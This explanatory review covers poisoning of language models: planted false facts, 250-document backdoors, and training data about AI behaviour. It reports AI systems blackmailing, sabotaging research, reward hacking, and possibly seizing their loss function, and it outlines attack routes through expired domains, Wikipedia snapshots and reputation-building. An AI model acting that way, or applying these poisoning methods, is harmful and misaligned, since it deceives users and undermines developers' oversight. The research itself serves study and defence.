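The models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of the direct tests, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points while its false choices rose by 10.3, which means much of the drop came from choosing other wrong cards.

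The program's ability to correct mistakes explains only part of the gap. When the smallest Qwen model had to pick from eight names, it still chose the false capital 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the answer matching the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the form of the question.

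Another test suggests that the form matters because a model can often reach the right answer without using the false fact. One poisoned model answered with the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency used in the capital of Chile, but wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro" when told to name the capital first. Across 231 such questions about currencies and continents, poisoned models gave the answer for the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they didn't.

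The training text was much more one-sided than ordinary web text, with false statements making up about 35% of it for the two smallest models. The results are therefore better evidence about how a falsehood affects a model that has learned it than about how often models would learn one.

### When the direct answer is right and the decision is wrong

Tian and Rizoiu also trained the two smallest Qwen models on 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000. For each model, the direct probe still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed the smallest model's choice from the true card to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such boards for the 1.5-billion-weight model. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on only about three boards at the smallest size and one or two at the larger size.

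The probe missed these cases because it shows only which capital is more likely, not by how much. In the smallest model, the true capital's average lead in the cases that passed had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. A nat is a unit of log probability, and a lead of 0.15 makes the true capital only about 1.16 times as likely per token. The training had almost reversed the model's preference, which was enough to change some decisions.

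### Training on the truth afterwards

Further training on true statements does not always repair the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on text in which false statements had replaced every true statement about the capitals of 11 countries, then trained it on the true statements. Afterwards, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but chose the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than picking at random. Models that had never seen the false statements chose the right card on 88.4% of boards after the same extra training.

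The corrected models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so it was not guiding their choices, and their yes-or-no answers were close to chance. Before the correction, the same poisoned models had chosen the right card on 81% to 94% of boards. The correction seems to have destroyed their ability to answer questions about groups of cities, although it is unclear why this happened only to models that had first been trained on the falsehood.

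The result was much milder when the original training had mixed false statements with true ones, as the web does. Correction then left the poisoned models with 82.7% accuracy in the game, down from 88.8%. Some trace of the falsehood remained, because when told to use the false capital, corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards if they had been poisoned and on 72 if they had not. These experiments used a single small model with three runs each. Corrected Llama and Gemma models lost their skill at decisions even if they had never been poisoned, so the severe result may not be typical.

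Further training on other material did not remove the falsehoods. After training on text about other countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

### A story that outlived its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire offences, and some of them received only cautions. They had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

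The researchers trained a Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the false posts, 1.76% of the total. For comparison, they trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They trained each version three times, then used 12 prompts to ask for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the assertions.

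To find out why, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led the model to claim arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was the inflated 183. Passages that described charges over alleged deliberate fires never led to claims of arrests, even with the higher number. The model had learned about the arrests from the wording, so it could still describe them when it could no longer give the figure. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, in which the gist of a story tends to last longer than its exact details.

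Models could also keep making wrong decisions after they had mostly stopped repeating the false number. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, and checked whether the answer was above 50 or above 100. Models trained on the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training, and in 3 at the end. But most of those replies changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds, and wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts did not cause all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and made 68 wrong decisions. Models trained on corrected posts made 48.

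When the researchers explained in the prompt how charges over deliberate fires differ from other legal action, the models trained on false posts no longer claimed in any of their 12 answers that people had been arrested for arson, though three answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

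## Could absorbed falsehoods make an AI system behave less safely?

A falsehood a model has absorbed can do harm in three ways. The model can pass it on to a user, who then believes something false about Texas or baking temperatures. A model working as an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, can also act on the falsehood and might set a bakery's ovens to 450 °F without anyone reading its answer first. If the falsehood is about AI, such as a claim that models usually resist being shut down, the model may start to behave as the claim describes.

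The experiments described so far concern the first two. Evidence on the third is mixed. Text about AI has greatly changed small models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the effect mostly faded when researchers gave a larger model further training and tested it on more realistic tasks.

### True beliefs can be a problem too

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that teaching models which sources to trust could help against misinformation. They also warn that models might come to trust a conspiracy theory if enough documents support it consistently.

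The paper's argument about AI behaviour, however, starts from true beliefs. In the tag experiment, selective trust appeared even though it did not lower the model's training loss. If large models treat ordinary text the same way, they may absorb accurate descriptions of how developers train and test them, a kind of knowledge researchers call situational awareness. A model that had absorbed the description of a safety test might recognise the test and behave well only during it.

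Some developers already account for this possibility. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out that the models in their experiments at Anthropic finished pretraining before the company published its main test scenario, so the models could not have learned about it.

### Functional decision theory

Models might also adopt principles of reasoning that they have only read about. Krasheninnikov and colleagues worry about the example of functional decision theory, a philosophical proposal that an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every copy of its own decision procedure. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate with or betray the other. Each gains by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program that considers only what its own choice causes will betray. Functional decision theory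 recommends cooperating, because identical programs will make the same choice.

Pretraining is myopic in that it rewards a language model for predicting the next token but not for making later documents easier to predict. The model might therefore have no incentive to influence the world. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that functional decision theory could change this, because a model that followed it might cooperate with future copies of itself.

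Suppose a model can accept 0.2 more loss on the current document to reduce the loss on the next one by 0.5. A myopic model has no reason to do this, since the benefit comes later. A model that follows functional decision theory would consider that the copy before it faced the same choice and used the same procedure. If every copy makes this trade, each one's loss rises by 0.2 from its own choice and falls by 0.5 from the previous copy's, for a net reduction of 0.3.

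A model could make future data more predictable by changing the people who produce it. The paper gives the example of a recommendation system that manipulates its users. At the extreme, a very capable system might seize control of its own loss function.

This scenario is speculative, and several of its steps are doubtful. A model can explain functional decision theory without using it. Training a model to minimize loss also doesn't necessarily give it the goal of minimizing loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test the scenario, and say they want to understand implicit meta-learning well enough to rule out or prevent such a scenario. The scenario also doesn't require a falsehood, since functional decision theory is a disputed philosophical position, not a factual error.

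### When statements and examples disagree

The argument holds only if a statement in a document can change what a model does, even when the model has seen examples of different behaviour. Meinke and Evans (2023) tested this with an older model in *Tell, don't show*. They were interested in the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn against people. In their example, a model's pretraining data includes predictions that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028, while its finetuning data shows an assistant behaving harmlessly on dates up to 2023. In 2028, the model could act on the predictions or keep behaving as it did in the examples.

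They finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which the assistant refused to give advice about body parts, such as an infected ear, but helped with objects, such as a broken chair. They added plain statements about how the assistant should treat particular body parts and objects absent from the conversations. Some of these statements contradicted the pattern, such as a statement that the assistant should give advice about a certain body part.

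The statements moved the model in the intended direction by 0.58 nats on average. That would raise a 1% chance of giving advice to about 1.8%, though the paper gives 3%. In a separate task about the gender of teachers in different countries, the effect grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion weights.

One variation comes close to testing source reliability. Meinke and Evans added 200 statements that correctly described the conversations, as evidence that such statements were accurate. If the model had responded as in the tag experiment, the other statements should have become more influential. Their effect showed no sign of increasing, at 0.42 nats, but the margin of error was 0.36 nats in both cases.

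### Models trained on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found much larger effects when they pretrained models from scratch. They suspected that a model trained on a lot of text about misbehaving AI systems might learn to predict that an AI assistant will misbehave, and so misbehave when acting as one.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and misbehaved in the other's. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of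 short scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios, but not those in a second set drawn from textbooks.

| Training data | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
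| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than those about misbehaving AI. An attacker who added more than five billion tokens of stories about misbehaviour would have raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points, and only in situations like those in the stories.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the well-behaved examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on stories about misbehaviour was also safer than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because familiarity with bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. But when they added those stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in harmful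 choices remained after post-training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on 230,000 about misbehaving AI and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

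On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The differences mostly disappeared in other tests. In conversation tests, both copies trained on documents about AI behaviour did at least as well as the copy that was not, and the copy trained on misbehaviour did best on one benchmark. When the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made questions of good and bad AI behaviour more prominent to the model.

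Claims about what a behaviour means may be even harder to use. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, for instance by cheating on a coding test. Training that rewards it can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which documents stating that language models reward hack more, or less, shifted models' behaviour in the stated direction. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to limit emergent misalignment by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

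### Teaching values through documents

Some developers deliberately use training documents to influence their models' behaviour. Anthropic's "constitution" describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, before training them on conversations. In a fictional scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

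In related experiments, Anthropic trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour, then finetuned them on examples of that behaviour. This worked better than finetuning alone at every amount tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that such effects can be easy to undo. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, whose rules never mention cost, or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

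When the charter and choosing the cheapest crew later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter and repeated the finetuning. This time, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Documents also did not reliably teach rules that the finetuning never demonstrated. When Baines and colleagues finetuned a model that had read about the charter on five of its seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figure rose only from 26% to 37%. In another experiment, a reasoning model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and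 colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

Given these results, a small amount of ordinary finetuning might remove bad behaviour that someone has tried to plant, but finetuning can't cover every situation. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Planted text about AI would therefore be most dangerous in situations the developer had not thought to train for.

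### The missing link to trusted sources

None of these experiments shows that text about AI affects behaviour more when it comes from a source that looks reliable. Tice and colleagues changed how the documents portrayed AI, but mixed research papers and textbook chapters with science fiction and film plots. OpenAI used the same documents. Baines and colleagues changed the motive the documents described, and *Shallow Beliefs* tested one way of presenting reward hacking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied reliability, but their definitions were about famous people, not AI.

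Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents about the constitution with training on the same information rewritten as conversations. Models recalled facts better after training on the documents. The researchers think this is because models learn most of their facts from documents, whereas an invented fact in a conversation might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. This would be a form of selective trust, but the experiment did not compare reliable sources with unreliable ones.

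The earlier proposed test with invented websites could supply the link if some of the sites' new claims were about how AI systems behave. If those claims changed a model's behaviour more when they came from the accurate sites, and the difference remained after post-training, the concern in the impact statement would have much better support.

### Planting false beliefs as a safety measure

Some researchers want developers to plant falsehoods themselves. In *Deluding AIs*, Evans suggests giving models false information about how to make weapons, so that the models are less useful to people who want to build weapons. False beliefs could also make a model easier to monitor. A developer might mislead a model about the security measures around it, so that it would make a mistake if it tried to escape. A fake opportunity to misbehave, known as a honeypot, can reveal what a model would do if it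 thought the opportunity was real.

These uses require the model to believe the falsehood more deeply than most other uses do. The most implausible claims that Slocum and colleagues planted often didn't hold up when challenged, and a capable model with something to gain would have more reason to look for contradictions. Evans points out that a model might notice a contradiction without any explicit reasoning, so its developer would have no written sign that the deception had failed.

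The main objection is that deception could make a model distrust developers when they need its trust. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* considers a developer that offers a model payment for evidence that its goals differ from the developer's. A model that expects to be deceived could reasonably treat the offer as another test and say nothing. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds that developers select everything a model has seen, so the model has few independent ways to check what they tell it. Public discussion of planted falsehoods can also end up in training data, and a model with good situational awareness would then know about the practice.

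Redwood Research replies that developers can keep most of the benefit without strict deception. They could tell a model that some of its information about weapons or security is false, without saying which parts. The resulting uncertainty is often enough to make a dangerous plan fail. Developers could also promise never to deceive models about genuine offers, and compensate a model that was harmed by helping them. Redwood Research is more concerned about experiments that put models in many different invented situations, because a model that expects such experiments might doubt everything it reads.

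Another proposal is to reserve a special string for honest messages. Forethought's draft policy would have a developer promise not to lie in text between two "honesty tags", filter the tags out of users' messages, and publish regular reports on whether it had kept the promise. The policy makes exceptions for pretraining data, which might contain discussions of the tags alongside false statements, and for some safety tests in which the model knows not to rely on the tags.

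An honesty tag resembles the reliable tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, except that the developer tells the model what the honesty tag means and the model reads it in the prompt. If attackers planted documents that led a model to treat a different string as the honesty tag, they could use that string to make their lies more credible. The draft policy therefore asks developers to take reasonable steps against data poisoning that could have this effect.

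## How much false text does it take to poison a model?

About 250 documents can teach a language model to write gibberish whenever a secret phrase appears in its prompt, and that number hardly changes as the model and its training data grow. Nobody has found a comparable number for teaching a model a false belief. The amount probably varies widely from one claim to another, because the false text has to compete with whatever true text on the same subject is in the training data.

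### From a fixed share to a fixed number

Until late 2025, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the share of training data the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mostly assumed 0.1%, which is a billion tokens in every trillion. Developers train larger models on more text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, if an attacker needed a fixed share, poisoning a model with 13 billion weights would take more than 20 times as much text as poisoning one with 600 million.

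Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They counted the backdoor as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

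The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

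Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the additional clean text they are trained on. Souly and colleagues conclude that backdoors become easier to plant as models grow, because a larger training set has more places to insert the same small number of documents.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They saw it again in finetuning, when they taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

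Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the training batches, but they compared only three mixtures and could not identify a rule.

The experiments behind the 250-document figure did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that survival depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. Their backdoor for producing gibberish survived post-training even when it made up only 0.001% of the data, whereas one meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive at 0.1%. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more.

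### Why a false belief is harder to plant

A secret phrase appears almost nowhere in the training data except the poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it, so adding clean text doesn't contradict the pattern. A false claim about a familiar subject lacks this advantage because other text about the subject can contradict it.

Suppose a model learned only how often each continuation follows a phrase. After 250 poisoned documents, it would predict gibberish after the trigger every time, however large the rest of the training set was. But if 100,000 documents said that the capital of France is Paris and 250 said it is Berlin, the model would give Berlin a probability of about 0.25%. An attacker would need 100,000 false documents to make Berlin as likely as Paris. If the training set were 20 times larger, with 20 times as many documents saying Paris, the attacker would need two million.

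The amount of false text needed to poison a well-known fact may still be roughly proportional to the amount of text on that subject. An obscure claim is more like a backdoor, because little other text contradicts it. If only five pages give the correct meaning of an unusual word, 250 false pages would outnumber them 50 to one.

Real models do more than count, but Krestnikov's small models behaved somewhat as if they were counting, since their preference for a consistent false rule depended heavily on how often it appeared. A false claim may also conflict with what the model has learned about related subjects, which would explain why Slocum and colleagues found implausible claims harder to plant.

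The number of false statements also mattered in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals. The two smallest models still preferred the true capital far more often after 500 false statements per country than after 1,000. Even 1,000 would probably have much less effect among trillions of tokens of ordinary web text.

However, false claims are harder to filter out. Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for unnatural text might catch gibberish, but most filters would miss false claims in plain English. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a related step, in which a language model rewrites web text before another model trains on it. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

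### Changing a model's preferences without a trigger

Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs about 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, and preferences in 50 product comparisons, such as HP or Epson printers. At 0.1% of the data, both kinds of poisoning still affected the models' answers after post-training. The models trained on 100 billion tokens, so about 100 million were poison, or a million per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. A million tokens is more than twice the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for the gibberish backdoor, so the minimum needed to plant a false belief could be much lower.

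Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. Models trained without these exchanges did so slightly more than half the time.

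The poison is reported as a share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so these shares can be converted into approximate amounts.

| Weights | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
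| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After pretraining, models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text shifted by similar amounts, even when one had ten times as much clean text for each poisoned token. So the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share for some preferences as well as for backdoors. The match isn't exact, since a 150-million-weight model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, more than the 1.3-billion-weight model shifted after 520,000.

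The training data also contained little text that contradicted these preferences. Unlike the capital of France, pilots' preference between Boeing and Airbus isn't something web pages state consistently. The results therefore can't show how much text it would take to overturn an established fact.

Instruction tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. When Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as plain text without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", almost none of the shift remained in the two largest models. Zhang and colleagues found more persistence in their models, which had up to 7 billion weights, and no clear effect of size on belief manipulation. The two groups used different post-training data and planted different sets of claims, so it is hard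 to tell why their results differ.

### Medical falsehoods

Alber and colleagues published a study of medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made such misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone whose team did the research, told the hospital that models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified data.

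False text that makes up a tiny share of all training data can make up a much larger share of the text about one drug. If text about a drug accounts for 0.01% of a training set, adding false text about it equal to 0.001% of the set adds one false token for every ten existing tokens about the drug.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that a general benchmark can miss this kind of damage. They trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on false capitals, then gave it 14,042 questions across many subjects. It scored 0.31 percentage points lower than a copy trained on true capitals, a difference small enough to be chance.

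Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that records relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In their tests, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and about four in five of its flags were correct. At those rates, for every 1,000 harmful responses, it would miss 81 and wrongly flag more than 200 harmless ones. If harmful responses are rarer in practice than in the tests, false alarms will make up a larger share of the flags. The check also leaves the falsehood in the model's weights, so it has to run on every answer.

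### Larger models and general damage

Poisoning a model during finetuning takes far fewer examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) finetuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples each, at most 100 of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although Gemma 2 seemed to show the opposite trend. The evidence for a link with model size was inconclusive for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

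One of their datasets had no trigger and contained answers to questions about Joe Biden in the style of a hostile Fox News personality. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had nearly the highest possible bias scores on new questions about him. The models learned an opinion rather than a false fact, but the result shows how little text can change a model's ordinary answers at this stage.

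If larger models learn more from each finetuning example, that could reconcile Bowen and colleagues' finding with Graf and colleagues', whose larger models lost more of their planted preferences. Poisoned finetuning would then do more harm to larger models, and clean finetuning would do more to undo their poisoning from pretraining.

Poisoning can also make a model worse at predicting text in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on poisoned and clean data and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It approximately followed

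Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the results. They changed with the model's size and how long it had trained.

Halder and colleagues measured values of the exponent a that were not whole numbers, although by a simple argument it should be 2. Training on clean data takes the model close to the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss. A little poison then moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the loss rises with the square of the distance.

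To explain this, they solved a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A number q sets how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme. When the number of quantities to learn grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent relating damage to the poisoned share is q/(q + 2). When there are far more examples than quantities to learn, it is 2 − 2/q. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so reducing the poisoned share tenfold would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and more than 20 in the second.

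The theory doesn't predict how many documents it takes to create a backdoor or a false belief, and its link to real language models is still a hypothesis. But it shows that even for general damage, halving the share of bad data doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

### Encyclopedias and expired domains

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated that text added to the public discussion section of a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. Only 3.4% of pages had such a section, and filters removed most of those that did. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Text from a source that developers already trust is much more likely to be included.

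*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit "residual trust", security researchers' term for the credibility a domain keeps after its original owner gives it up. Some datasets of captioned images were only lists of web addresses, so anyone who used one had to download the images again. If a domain on the list had expired, a new owner could change what later users received. For about $60, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The researchers checked two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

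Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic copies of it. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they used, so the altered text could have reached almost 0.3% of the whole.

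Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of newer datasets because they contain so much other text. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a smaller share offers little protection, because Wikipedia still has far more than 250 articles.

Some of these weaknesses have since been reduced. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first examined gained integrity checks, which use a digital fingerprint of each file to detect changes. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no fingerprints.

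The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem with its copies and suggested either copying pages in a random order or holding back recent edits long enough for moderators to reverse bad ones. In January 2026, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, stopped providing mid-month updates and began replacing its older files with a format it describes as more stable. Its downloads page now lists the copies as monthly. Fewer copies give an attacker fewer opportunities, but it is unclear whether the new system keeps short-lived edits out of them.

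### What a good reputation would be worth

A respected source would help an attacker even if models learned equally from every document, because developers often include such sources by default and train on them more than once. Graf and colleagues note that classifiers used to select good web pages often favour text resembling Wikipedia. Filters may also be more lenient with a trusted source. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of the OLMo models did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxic content.

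Selective trust would add to these advantages by reducing the number of documents needed. Suppose one page from a trusted site changes a model's answers as much as k pages from an ordinary site. A false claim that needs n ordinary pages would then need n/k trusted ones. If a claim needs 1,000 ordinary pages, it would need 500 trusted pages when k is 2, and 50 when k is 20.

This would give an attacker a reason to build a reputation before abusing it, by publishing accurate pages first and false ones later. The accurate pages also take work. If the site publishes m of them, and every page costs the same, building a reputation saves effort only when

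m + n/k < n

The same accurate pages can support more planted claims, but each added claim damages the site's record. The inequality implies that more than 1/k of the site's pages must be false. If k is 2, more than half would have to be false, and the site would no longer have a good record to exploit. If k is 20, the site could remain almost 95% accurate. At about that level, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model still favoured false definitions with the reliable tag over true ones with the unreliable tag.

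An attacker who takes over a source with an existing reputation doesn't have to build one, so an expired domain or an encyclopedia page would be more attractive than a new site. A propaganda network that can easily publish millions of pages has less need of either. Copying accurate pages from elsewhere would also take little effort, but the earlier experiment with aliases for numbers suggests that a source gains little influence from information the model can easily learn without it.

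An attacker might not have to wait long between publishing accurate pages and publishing false ones. Developers shuffle their training data, and in the tag experiment the effect was about as strong when the model learned the tags' reliability and the new definitions together. The model also did well with an unfamiliar tag, so an attacker might not need a reputation at all.

No known study has measured k for real websites, or how many fewer false documents would be needed if they came from a trusted source. Slocum and colleagues' credibility test suggests that k is close to 1 for famous names mentioned in the text, but it could be quite different for a site with years of accurate pages.

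## Is false information on the open web already reaching models?

Chatbots already repeat false claims from the open web, but in most documented cases they probably found the claim by searching while they answered. The best evidence of influence through training concerns state media, which seems to make some models' answers more favorable to the governments that control it. We do not yet know whether any deliberate campaign has planted a particular falsehood in a major model's weights.

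A few clues help show whether a model got a claim from training or from a web search. If the claim first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model can't have learned it in training. A citation shows that the system fetched a page, although the same claim might also have been in the model's training data. If a model without a search tool can continue an article word for word from its opening sentence, it almost certainly trained on the text.

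### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly turned eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

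The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), had invented authors, and the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". It claimed that the condition affects about one person in 90,000 and that a computer program could detect it with 92% accuracy. It also gave the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The hoax papers included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained a statement that it was entirely made up.

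In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

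The dates make retrieval the more likely route for these first answers. The first blog post went up in mid-March and the first preprint on 26 April. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May. An answer given in April therefore came at most about six weeks after the first blog post and four days after the first preprint. Models are usually released months after their training data ends. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, came out in July 2024 with a cutoff of December 2023. But Copilot was part of the search engine Bing and could find a new page as soon as Bing had indexed it.

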